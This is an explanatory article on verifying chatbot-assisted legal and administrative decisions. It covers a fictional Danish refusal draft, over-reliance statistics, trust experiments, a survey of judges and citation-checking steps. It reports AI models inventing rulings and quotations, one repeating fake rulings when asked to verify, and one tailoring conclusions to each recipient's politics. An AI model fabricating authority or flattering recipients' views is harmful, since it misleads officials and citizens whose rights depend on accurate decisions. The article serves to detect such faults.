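# Checking AI-assisted legal and administrative decisions: trust in chatbot answers, the reverse Turing test and accountability

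## How chatbots enter legal and administrative decisions, and what there is to check

An AI-assisted decision is a legal or administrative decision that a person signs but for which an AI system supplied research, facts, a draft or a recommendation. The person may be a judge, a town hall caseworker or a minister. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM works by continuing text, and it can write fluent answers whether or not they have a sound basis. Somebody then has to check the result, whether that is the official before signing, a superior, an appeals board, a court, or the person who receives the decision and must decide whether to challenge it.

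### Why decisions come with reasons

An administrative decision, such as one on a permit, a fine or a benefit, settles what a particular person may have or must do. In most European legal systems, the authority must send reasons with the decision, at least when it refuses a request. Denmark and Germany impose this duty generally in their administrative procedure acts, while France and Britain achieve much the same result through particular statutes and case law. The statement of reasons is the written account of the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them.

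The duty to give reasons seems to have grown out of the right to complain. A parent who reads only the word "refused" cannot tell whether the municipality got the diagnosis wrong, misread the statute or lost the doctor's letter, and so doesn't know what to dispute. A reviewing judge has the same difficulty, because the court must examine how the authority decided and a bare refusal doesn't show that. Writing reasons also makes officials check their own decisions. An official who has to explain why an illness is not serious may find that she can't, and change her mind before the letter goes out. This check is the benefit most at risk when a machine writes the text, because the parent and the judge still get a written explanation but no official has had to work it out.

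Danish law gives a fair idea of the minimum reasons a decision should contain. According to Ankestyrelsen's *Handicapsagsbarometret 2025* (2025), a review by the national social appeals board, a municipality that rejects an application wholly or partly must cite the legal rules, give the main considerations behind any discretionary judgement, and briefly set out the facts that significantly affected the decision. The board's lawyers read 385 unappealed decisions on compensation for lost earnings, drawn from all 98 municipalities. They found legal defects in 54% and inadequate reasons in a third, and would have overturned 48%. These decisions were ordinary municipal casework, mostly from 2023 and 2024, so anyone who checks machine drafts should not assume that human drafts are of a high standard.

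### How a language model produces an answer

Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, explains to lawyers how these models are trained. Developers gather books, articles and web pages and split the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. They feed the model incomplete passages, it predicts the missing token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that likely continuations get higher probabilities. After enough rounds, the output is grammatical. Further training on pairs of questions and answers, or on feedback from human raters, makes the output more likely to make sense as an answer. Nobody enters the rules of Danish social law, and the model has statistical relationships between words, which usually match the law where many people have written about it correctly.

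To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In an invented example, the letter so far reads "The illness has lasted", and the model gives "six months" a probability of 0.6, "twelve months" 0.3 and "three months" 0.1 (treating each phrase as one token). A setting called the temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the software picks. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 1 nothing changes. With T = 0.5 the three become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and with T = 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A low temperature therefore makes the output more predictable, but not more accurate. If the child has in fact been ill for twelve months, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the software more likely to pick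 the wrong answer, "six months".

A caseworker can make the right number by far the most likely continuation by pasting the doctor's letter into the prompt, or by using a chatbot that searches a database before it answers. But the chatbot is still predicting a continuation, so it can still hallucinate, inventing a case, quotation or fact and presenting it as fluently as the rest of the answer. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) attributes hallucinations to an architecture that favours fluent language over factual accuracy. Fluency is at least weak evidence of a human author's knowledge, since someone who writes a clean paragraph about a statute has probably read it, but the same can't be inferred from an LLM's fluency.

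### Where the text comes in

Citizens sometimes consult a chatbot before any official has seen their case. Gultekin-Várkonyi points to the justice chatbots that the UK government provides for citizens' legal questions. The citizen then decides whether to apply, appeal or give up. This decision is the hardest to check afterwards, because someone who wrongly concludes that a claim is hopeless never sends it, and no authority opens a file.

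The best overview of chatbot use inside government is *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, which covers Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Swiss officials use GovGPT, built on Meta's LLaMA model, for research. Hamburg has LLMoin and Baden-Württemberg has F13, both of which also summarise documents. Summaries need a different check from research, where the risk is a false statement, because a bad summary of a case file may just omit the sentence that should have decided the case. Governments adopt and drop these tools quickly. Britain's Redbox had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Justice agreed with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants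 ChatGPT Enterprise.

An LLM can also draft the decision itself. Pesch cites a project by the German states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria to develop a generative model for their courts, and a Colombian judge who said in 2023 that he had used ChatGPT in a ruling. Gultekin-Várkonyi recounts that in July 2025 Judge Julien Xavier Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion that contained fabricated quotations and a case that apparently never existed.

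Chatbot text can also enter a decision through a lawyer's draft. In some courts, particularly American ones, judges invite a party's lawyer to draft an order for them to sign. If the lawyer writes the draft with a chatbot and the judge signs it, chatbot text becomes the court's order even though nobody at the court used an AI system. A survey of government software would miss this use of AI.

Much less is known about how officials use their chatbots than about which ones they have. A freedom of information request by *New Scientist* produced seven fairly simple questions that the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT; the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, the ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his function as minister. Wildberger had told the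 newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with one to structure his thoughts, which is consistent with the ministry's reply only if this use is not part of his work as minister.

Lacking real prompts, AlgorithmWatch wrote some that officials might plausibly use and varied the details. In one test, a model drafted replies to two politicians' offices about regulating AI. It wrote to a Social Democrat's office that the evidence better supported strong regulation, and to a Christian Democrat's office that it better supported caution, with "medium confidence" both times. The test cannot show what changed the answer, because the two emails differed in the views they expressed as well as in the name at the top, and the prompt included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. In a cleaner test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out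 of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many people would instead give extra weight to an argument that its usual opponents accept.

AlgorithmWatch describes these tests as small-scale and preliminary, and it also found that similar changes sometimes made no difference. The tests can't show how often such swings happen. They do show a kind of fault that a search for false statements would miss, because the 0.58 answer may contain no false statements.

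### Parent A and an invented draft

For example, Parent A has cut down on paid work to look after a sick child and asks the municipality to make up the lost pay. The claim falls under section 87 of the Danish Child's Act (*barnets lov*), which took over the content of section 42 of the Social Services Act in January 2024. Københavns Kommune's *Orientering om betingelser for tabt arbejdsfortjeneste og udviklingen i antal af borgere* (2026) cites section 87 as the basis for current awards. The municipality must pay if the child is under 18, lives at home and has either a substantial and permanent impairment or a certain kind of illness, if home care is a necessary consequence, and if it is most expedient for the mother or father to provide it. The amount is based on the parent's earlier gross pay, up to 35,247 kroner a month in 2024.

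The difficult requirement is "an illness of a certain kind". A common English translation has "serious, chronic or long-term illness", which reads like three alternatives, so that a mild allergy lasting for years would qualify. The Danish phrase, *indgribende kronisk eller langvarig lidelse*, has no comma after the first adjective, so the illness must be serious and also either chronic or long-term. The appeals board, Ankestyrelsen, repeats this in its *Juridisk serviceeftersyn om personkredsen for tabt arbejdsfortjeneste* (2025), a review of 64 municipal decisions, quoting its earlier ruling 23-17 that a child's illness must be both long-lasting and serious. An LLM or a caseworker with only the English text could easily misread the requirement.

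In its guidance *Vejledning om hjælp og støtte til børn og unge med funktionsnedsættelse* (2024), the social ministry (Social- og Boligministeriet) defines a serious illness as one with grave consequences in daily life. A long-term illness normally lasts a year or more and a chronic illness normally lasts several years, though the ministry does not rule out help for an illness shorter than a year. A diagnosis does not decide whether an illness qualifies.

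An older ruling shows how reasons can tie facts to these words. Ankestyrelsen (2002) turned down the mother of a baby born ten weeks early at 1,150 grams, although a consultant had recommended another six months at home. The board accepted the medical history but held that a raised risk of complications from infections, and the doctors' view that home care was advisable, did not amount to a serious chronic or long-term illness. Because the board explained this, a reader who disagrees, as the lower tribunal had, can see exactly which part of the reasoning to dispute.

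Suppose Parent A's caseworker gives the file to a chatbot and gets back this draft. The case, file and draft are fictional.

> The municipality refuses your application for compensation for lost earnings under section 87 of the Child's Act. Your daughter, aged seven, has had an inflammatory joint disease since January. The hospital's letter of 4 May shows that the illness will last eight months. In ruling 999-24 the appeals board held that an illness must last at least a year. Your daughter does not have a serious, chronic or long-term illness, so you have no right to compensation.

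The refusal has the statute, facts, precedent and conclusion of a proper one, but the precedent, ruling 999-24, does not exist. And in the letter of 4 May, which is in the file, the consultant wrote that the *treatment* would take eight months and that she could not yet say how long the illness would last.

### Three questions about one draft

**Are its sources and facts real?** The ruling it cites does not exist, which a search will show. The error about the hospital letter is harder to find because the letter exists, has the right date and contains the words "eight months". A hurried caseworker who opens the letter and looks only for that number will miss the error.

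**Do its reasons justify the result?** Suppose the caseworker corrects both faults by citing the real ruling 23-17 and copying the consultant's sentence accurately. The refusal still does not hold, because the length of a treatment does not establish the length of an illness. The corrected draft also has nothing on how the disease affects the girl's daily life, which is what "serious" means. Ankestyrelsen criticised a real refusal that had a similar gap on duration. A municipality had turned down the parents of a ten-year-old girl with allergic asthma because she might grow out of it, and the board said the municipality had to obtain medical evidence of how long the illness would last before it could decide. In another case, the municipality had asked a doctor how long a child's anxiety would last. The doctor expected six to twelve months, and the board agreed with the refusal.

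A draft can also reach a defensible decision by relying on a ruling that doesn't exist. If the consultant had written that the girl would be well within eight months of falling ill, a refusal might have been defensible under the real rulings, even though the draft based it on the imaginary ruling 999-24. The municipality still could not send the draft, because Parent A would be unable to find that ruling and argue against it.

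**Did the stated reasons produce the refusal?** Suppose now that the consultant expects a full recovery within eight months, the effects on daily life are slight, and the letter explains both points with genuine sources. Suppose also that the caseworker's prompt began "Write a refusal for this file", and that the model would have generated one whatever the consultant had written. The letter then contains a justification, meaning reasons that show the decision is legally correct. It lacks a faithful explanation, which would name the factors that produced the output, in this case the caseworker's instruction. A letter that gave only that instruction as its reason would be faithful, but it would not show that the refusal was legally correct.

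Lawyers can reasonably doubt how much this last question matters for a single letter. Nobody asks a human caseworker to explain what her neurons did, and Parent A is protected by being able to test the stated reasons against the law, whoever or whatever wrote them. But Danish law requires the stated grounds to be truthful as well as sufficient. A practical worry is that a prompt that produces a defensible refusal for Parent A will produce an indefensible one for the next parent, whose child is sicker. Even the administrative Turing test, a proposed procedure in which a senior official compares a human and a machine draft without knowing which is which, would show which letter is more convincing but not what caused it to be written that way.

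### Trust and reliance

Whether any of these faults reaches Parent A depends on what the caseworker does with the draft. Trust is the expectation that a tool will get things right, while reliance is acting on its output, such as by signing the draft or dropping an appeal because of a chatbot's answer. The two often go together, and Gultekin-Várkonyi treats the assumption that AI output is inherently trustworthy as a reason why professionals defer to it. But a caseworker who distrusts chatbots may still sign because she has thirty files left, and a parent who trusts one completely may still call a lawyer.

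The harm comes from acting on a wrong answer, so a questionnaire about trust cannot measure how many wrong refusals an authority sent. Counting over-reliance, which means following a machine's answer when it is wrong, requires cases where somebody already knows the right answer. Otherwise, the authority cannot distinguish a caseworker who signs a correct draft without reading it from one who checked it.

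## Measuring how far citizens and officials rely on machine answers

Measuring reliance is mostly counting, once someone has settled the right answers in advance. A researcher gives people a set of cases, each with a machine answer, records what they decide, and sorts the cases by whether the machine was right and whether the person followed it.

### The reliance table

In an invented example, a caseworker decides 100 applications. A chatbot recommends granting or refusing each one, and it is right 80 times.

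| | Caseworker follows it | Caseworker rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 76 (right decision) | 4 (wrong decision) | 80 |
| Chatbot wrong | 14 (wrong decision) | 6 (right decision) | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Over-reliance is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that the caseworker followed, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that she rejected, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. She followed a right answer in 76 cases and rejected a wrong one in 6. Each case has only two possible outcomes, so rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, and she decided 82 of the 100 cases correctly despite her high over-reliance. If she would have got 75 right on her own, she did better with the chatbot than without it, and slightly better than the chatbot alone, which got 80 right.

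The gain of seven cases is a net figure, and some applicants are worse off. Suppose that the caseworker, working alone, would have correctly decided 15 of the 20 cases the chatbot got wrong. With the chatbot she gets 6 of them right, so at least nine people receive a wrong decision because of its advice. In the other 80 cases, her right decisions rise from 60 to 76. An authority that reports only the improvement from 75 to 82 leaves out those nine people, whose cases may be similar if the chatbot repeatedly gets the same rule wrong.

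For decisions with two possible outcomes, the share of right decisions is

*A* = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o*)

where *p* is the share of cases in which the machine is right, *f* is the share of its right answers that the person follows, and *o* is over-reliance. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82. At this level of machine accuracy, over-reliance barely threatens the average. A caseworker who followed all 20 wrong answers would still get 76 cases right, one more than on her own. But if the same caseworker, with the same habits, moves to a type of case in which the chatbot is right only 60 times in 100, she gets 69 right and would do better without it. Her break-even point is a chatbot that is right about 69 times in 100. A good result on parking permits therefore says little about compensation for lost earnings.

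The table also counts a caseworker as following the chatbot when she merely agrees with it. In five of the 14 cases where she followed a wrong answer, she might have made the same mistake alone. A researcher can distinguish reliance from agreement by asking for her decision before and after she sees the recommendation, though she may defend her first answer once she has given it. Alternatively, the researcher can show the recommendation to a random half of the caseworkers and compare the two groups' decisions. This doesn't change how they work, but it shows only the average effect, not which decisions the chatbot changed.

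Small numbers are a harder problem. The 70% comes from only 20 wrong answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the chatbot were right 98 times in 100, the same test would yield only two wrong answers, too few to estimate over-reliance. A researcher therefore needs more cases as the chatbot improves, unless she plants errors on purpose. She also needs a reliable answer key. An authority's old decisions can't serve as one until somebody has checked them, as the defects in the Danish decisions on lost earnings show.

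Researchers also need to define what counts as "following" a drafted letter. Suppose Parent A's caseworker notices that ruling 999-24 doesn't exist and deletes the reference, but signs the refusal with the misreading of the hospital letter still in it. She followed a wrong answer if researchers look only at the outcome, but if they count faults, she caught one of two, or one of three if they include the missing account of the girl's daily life. They should decide how to count before the study starts, because the results can look very different.

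### Legal advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

For citizens, the experiments closest to Parent A's situation concern legal advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) used 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts in an online legal advice forum. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT-4o and one from a specialist lawyer. In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK each read all 18 questions, nine with the chatbot's answer and nine with the lawyer's. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half saw a label showing who had written each answer. The others knew only that lawyers had written some of the answers and an LLM the rest.

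People rated their willingness to act on legal advice on a nine-point scale. Without labels, the LLM's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. With labels, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, too close to count as a difference. The researchers repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new participants and again found a preference for the LLM, 7.08 against 6.82. The preference therefore looks real but small, at between a quarter and half a point, and people were fairly willing to act on both kinds of advice.

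A third experiment tested whether people could tell lawyers' texts from LLM texts. Another 110 participants rated each unlabelled text from "definitely LLM generated" to "definitely lawyer generated". Their average score was 0.59, measured as the area under a curve that plots correct identifications of lawyers' texts against false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that a typical participant would rate a randomly chosen lawyer's text closer to "definitely lawyer generated" than a randomly chosen LLM text about 59 times in 100, counting ties as half. That is clearly better than chance across 110 people, but it would not be much help in deciding whether a lawyer or an LLM wrote a particular letter.

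It is unclear why people preferred the LLM's answers. They were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read by a standard readability score. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken complexity for quality. Only three lawyers took part, one for each field, so the result could partly reflect how those three write. Their answers were also unusually short for lawyers, who normally hedge at greater length.

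The experiments cannot measure over-reliance because nobody checked whether the advice was correct. In one of the planning questions, a homeowner was building a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and told him to put up a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised him to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or lies in a protected area. A homeowner who felt confident about ChatGPT's answer might give up a fence he was entitled to build, and the experiment would record his confidence only as a high rating.

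The participants were also paid £9 an hour to read about other people's disputes, and they had nothing to lose by agreeing with the advice. A parent with several months of lost pay at stake might check it more carefully, or less carefully if she can't afford a lawyer and the chatbot is free. We can't tell which from ratings of hypothetical advice.

### What changes when people know a machine was involved

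Labels seem to matter in the first of these experiments, but the evidence is weak. The LLM's rating hardly differed between the two groups, while the lawyers' rating was 7.30 with a label and 6.74 without one. Schneiders and colleagues think people may have felt that they ought to prefer a lawyer's advice. But the test for whether the label changed people's preference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit each hypothesis, gave what they call anecdotal support.

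Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, tested the label more directly. Participants read about a decision in a criminal case that could reasonably go either way, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole, and marked their own view on a scale of 0 to 100. They then read an argument for one side and marked their view again. The arguments were identical whether they were attributed to a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", so any difference between the two had to come from the label.

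In the first study, with 196 participants, an argument for parole moved people about 5 points towards it and an argument against moved them about 9 points away. In a second case, on an insanity plea, the shifts were about 9 and 7 points. The researchers found no reliable difference between the effects of the human and AI advisers. But people approved less of the AI. In the parole case they rated it 54 and the human 62, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the insanity case the ratings were 49 and 59.

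A second study compared the two advisers directly and asked 211 new participants to rate their trust on a scale from 0 to 5. They rated the AI slightly lower than the human on competence and reliability (3.14 against 3.47). The gap was much wider on moral qualities such as integrity and benevolence (2.54 against 3.48). The AI's argument still influenced participants as much as the human's did.

For measuring reliance, the most useful result is that people's trust in the adviser showed almost no correlation with how far their views shifted. Aydin and Malle found correlations between −0.10 and 0.03, where zero means that trust does not help predict the shift. With 211 participants, they could have missed a weak link, but almost certainly not a strong one. So if most caseworkers say they don't trust a chatbot, their authority has no good reason to conclude that they are checking its answers.

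Even this experiment measured shifts in opinion on a scale rather than actions, and its participants were observers who didn't have to sign anything. The researchers chose balanced cases and wrote sound arguments, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a bad argument from an AI, and over-reliance depends on that response.

People often grant law moral authority, meaning they take it as some evidence of what is right. In *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, Avery (2025) ran a survey and two experiments on court rulings and statutes, and found that the more a judge or legislature used AI, the less moral authority people granted the result.

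Evidence from Kenya points the other way, at least for research assistance. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports an experiment with 2,246 people, representative of the country by age, gender and region. Each read four short cases. In one, the government has banned motorcycle taxis from shopping malls to prevent injuries, and a man rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. A court, "guided by legal research" from either a human researcher or a special computer program, decides whether he broke the rule. Participants rated the legitimacy of the decisions at 3.51 out of 5 with human research and 3.49 with the program. How the court read the rule made a bigger difference, with ratings of 3.59 for decisions that followed its purpose and 3.40 for those that followed its wording.

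These findings conflict less than they seem to. Readers of unlabelled advice judge the text, and LLMs write confident, well-organised text. Readers who see an "AI" label can accept the argument while disliking its source, as in the parole case. A court ruling, unlike advice, binds people even when they find it unconvincing, so they have more reason to care who decided and how. Someone could therefore prefer a chatbot's explanation of their rights and still object to a judge using a chatbot to rule on them.

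The difference between the results from Kenya and those of Avery is harder to explain with confidence. In Kenya the program only did research, while Avery varied how extensively judges used AI, and a small amount of help may do little harm to a court's perceived legitimacy. The studies also took place in different legal settings and asked different questions, and people can see a ruling as legitimate without taking moral guidance from it. Kenya's backlog of about half a million cases may also make its citizens more open to anything that helps judges work faster. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that asked people in several countries the same questions about the same levels of AI use.

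None of this shows a citizen whether a particular ruling is correct. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) has the same limitation. It tested people's reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud, both involving an algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's result raised perceived trustworthiness more than making the algorithm open to inspection did, and some of the added trust extended to the human official, although the effects varied with the type of decision. An authority may welcome that trust, but if a fluent explanation raises trust in a wrong refusal as well as in a right one, Parent A could become less likely to appeal when she should.

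### What federal judges report

Unlike these participants, officials have training, responsibility and a caseload. The first question is whether they use the tools at all. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 US federal judges, and received 112 replies. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

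The most common tool was the AI research function in the legal database Westlaw, which 38% had used, while 29% had used ChatGPT. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks, 30% said they used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only two used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Two said they used it to make decisions, a phrase the survey did not define.

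Only 22.3% of the randomly selected judges replied, and those enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to do so. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in sampling. Of the 112 judges who replied, 69 had used AI. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had used it, the share among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Both extremes are implausible. But if the judges who didn't reply used AI half as often as those who did, which is plausible, the share would be about 38%, and the claim that most federal judges have used AI would be false.

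The direction of the error is unknown. Judges who like AI may have answered because the subject interested them, while others may have stayed silent to avoid disclosing their use. The survey is still much better than an online poll that anyone can join, and it supports the claim that AI use is far from rare among the judges who answered. Only six judges from the courts of appeals replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about those courts.

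The replies also show that self-reports can be unreliable. Fifteen judges who said "I don't use AI in my work" had reported a few questions earlier that they used one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. The researchers attributed this to oversight, infrequent use or both. Some judges may also not think of a search function in a legal database as AI. Reports about staff are even less reliable, since several judges didn't know whether their law clerks used AI. One judge knew of an experiment in which a clerk, after finishing a memo, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

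More importantly, the survey measures judges' use of AI, not their reliance on it. A judge who asks Westlaw's tool for leads and then reads every case is counted the same as one who copies the answer. One judge did describe how over-reliance might arise. When editing employees' work, this judge worried about missing a nuance that they would have noticed by doing the work themselves, and expected the risk to be greater with AI.

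### Testing officials for automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes two opposite tendencies that can distort how people use machine recommendations. Automation bias leads people to comply too much, and algorithm aversion leads them to comply too little. In the reliance table, automation bias adds to the 14 wrong answers followed, and algorithm aversion adds to the 4 right answers rejected. Earlier research that the paper reviews suggests that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. A municipal caseworker with a complicated file and a deadline faces both risks, and how far she has to answer to others depends on whether anyone reviews her decisions.

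Researchers tested for automation bias in public-sector decisions by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants stuck with the algorithm's prediction no more often than with the expert's, so the experiment found no sign that people defer to machines as such. A second experiment gave the same result.

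This null result means that people deferred no more to an algorithm than to an expert. They may still have deferred too much to both. Suppose 70% of caseworkers would sign a wrong refusal from a chatbot and 70% would sign the same refusal from a senior colleague. An experiment comparing the two would find no automation bias, even though most wrong refusals would still go out. A city deciding whether to buy a chatbot needs to know how often caseworkers would accept its wrong answers, as well as whether they would defer to it more than to a colleague.

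The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. But when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran this round shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. It is an open question whether that alertness lasts or exists in countries without such a scandal.

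Selective adherence is a reason to break the reliance table down by group. In the invented example, suppose that ten of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers concern minority applicants and ten concern everyone else. The caseworker follows nine of the ten for minority applicants and five of the ten for the others. Her over-reliance is still 70% overall, but it is 90% for minority applicants and 50% for the others. If the wrong answers are mostly refusals, minority applicants lose much more from her failure to check, even though the chatbot made the same number of mistakes about each group.

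A prediction about a teacher is also much simpler than an LLM's draft. A caseworker can fairly quickly compare a score with the rest of the evidence. A draft of Parent A's refusal contains facts, a statute and an argument, and she has to examine each separately before she can see what might contradict the draft. The draft may also save her the most tiring part of the job, which gives her a reason to keep it that she wouldn't have with a score. Over-reliance could therefore be higher with drafts than with scores, but this is an inference, and experiments that give judges or caseworkers faulty LLM drafts still seem to be rare.

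Reports of mishaps can't replace such experiments. When a judge withdraws an order that cites invented cases, that counts as one more wrong answer that somebody followed. But nobody publishes the invented cases that judges spotted before signing, so we can't use the reports to calculate how often people follow wrong answers.

A municipality could run a suitable trial with closed files. Independent lawyers would first agree on the right decision for each file. The municipality would randomly assign caseworkers to work alone or from LLM drafts, and would count final decisions and missed faults separately. If 40 caseworkers each handled 25 drafts, including five faulty ones, the trial would produce 200 chances to catch a faulty draft. A measured over-reliance of 70% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, or somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend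 to be similar.

Making half the drafts faulty would give the same number of chances with far fewer files. But the caseworkers would soon notice that the drafts were unreliable and start checking everything, which they have less reason to do when most drafts are fine. They would also know they were in a trial, and would probably read more carefully than on an ordinary working day. Even a well-run trial is therefore more likely to underestimate over-reliance than to exaggerate it.

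## Checking that sources and facts are real

Checking whether a draft's sources and facts are real takes less legal judgement than the rest of the review. A caseworker can discover that ruling 999-24 doesn't exist without having a view on whether Parent A should get the money. The barrister Matthew Lee writes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that any authority lawyers cite must exist and say what they claim it says. A caseworker has more to check, because her decision also depends on the facts in a file and a draft can leave out a ruling that supports the opposite decision.

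### The procedure, step by step

She starts by listing every claim in the draft that someone could look up. Parent A's refusal is five sentences long but contains at least eight: the section of the Child's Act, the girl's age, her diagnosis, when the illness began, the date of the hospital's letter, what the letter says about duration, the existence of ruling 999-24, and what that ruling held. The list helps her check every claim instead of only those that look odd, because invented claims often look normal.

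She then looks up each authority in an official database, which for a Danish decision means the state's legal database, Retsinformation, or the appeals board's own collection of rulings. This catches invented statutes and cases. A general web search is less reliable because it can return filings and articles that mention an invented case. Legal databases have the same problem because they include genuine judgments that quote the fakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases display such material. The caseworker therefore needs to open ruling 999-24 itself, not just find a search result that mentions it.

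*Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how Hala Jarbou, a federal judge in Michigan, thoroughly checked a citation. A government lawyer had cited *Taylor v. Hott*, an immigration case, at page 387 of a volume of appeal decisions. Jarbou found that page 387 fell in the middle of a different case, about commercial arbitration. A wrong page number could be a typing error, so she also searched for the case name in that appeals court and for the quoted sentence in any federal case, but found neither.

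Once the caseworker has the authority open, she reads the passage the draft relies on and checks that any quotation is accurate and that the passage supports the draft's claim. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A checker who stopped after finding each case in a database would have missed nearly half of these errors. The true share missed is probably higher, because the analysis covers only errors that somebody noticed, and invented cases are the easiest to notice.

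The authority must also still be good law, that is, in force on the relevant date and not displaced by a later statute or ruling. In Parent A's case, an LLM that has seen many years of Danish social law might well cite section 42 of the Social Services Act, which was the right provision until January 2024. The letter would then rest on the wrong law, even though the section existed and the quotation might be perfect. Reported errors of this kind are rare. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives counts of more than 15 for repealed laws and more than 30 for outdated advice, against about 1,500 for invented cases, but outdated law is also harder to spot.

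The caseworker then checks each fact, name and quotation against the file, reading enough of each document to see what the words refer to. In the consultant's letter, "eight months" refers to the treatment. Facts from outside the file need an independent source, such as a company register or a football fixture list.

Finally, she looks for authority that the draft omits. This is the hardest step, because all the earlier ones start from something on the page. Here she has to start from the legal question, which is how long a child's illness must last, and look especially for rulings in which parents won. She would quickly find the ministry's guidance, which does not rule out help for an illness shorter than a year and so contradicts the rule the draft attributes to ruling 999-24. She should also read whatever Parent A cited in the application. No search can prove that nothing is missing, so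 she has to decide when to stop, and it is reasonable to search longer before a refusal than before an award.

### Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer

Asking the chatbot whether ruling 999-24 is real does not replace these checks. The text that the chatbot is continuing now includes the ruling's number and a fluent account of what the appeals board held, so it is likely to answer "yes" whether or not the ruling exists.

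In a hypothetical example, 97% of a chatbot's citations are sound. When a user asks about them, the chatbot confirms 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the bad ones. Of the citations it confirms, 97.5% are sound, so the user learns almost nothing by asking. A look-up in a complete database confirms none of the invented cases. A chatbot that can search such a database is more useful, but the evidence is then the document it retrieves, which the caseworker should open herself.

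The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose first draft was written by the chatbot Claude. After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in it, the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original rulings. Korea JoongAng Daily's *No precedent for this* describes a case in which the Daegu High Court asked a lawyer to check the number of a Supreme Court ruling that didn't exist, and the lawyer replied with the number of another nonexistent ruling.

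### Why a few bad citations affect many drafts

Suppose, in another invented example, that each of the 20 citations in a draft is sound with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.54. The chance of at least one bad citation is therefore

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

or 46%. An error rate of 3% sounds low, yet nearly half of such drafts would contain a bad citation. To bring the chance below 5%, the tool could get only about one citation in 390 wrong.

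Spot checks often miss scattered errors. If exactly one of 20 citations is bad, a supervisor who checks five at random will find it only a quarter of the time.

In practice, however, errors tend to cluster, because whatever causes one invented case, such as an obscure question or a tool without a database, is likely to cause more. The Intellectual Property Court of Korea found that all eight precedents in one filing were fake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. In the American law clerk's experiment, ten out of eleven were fake.

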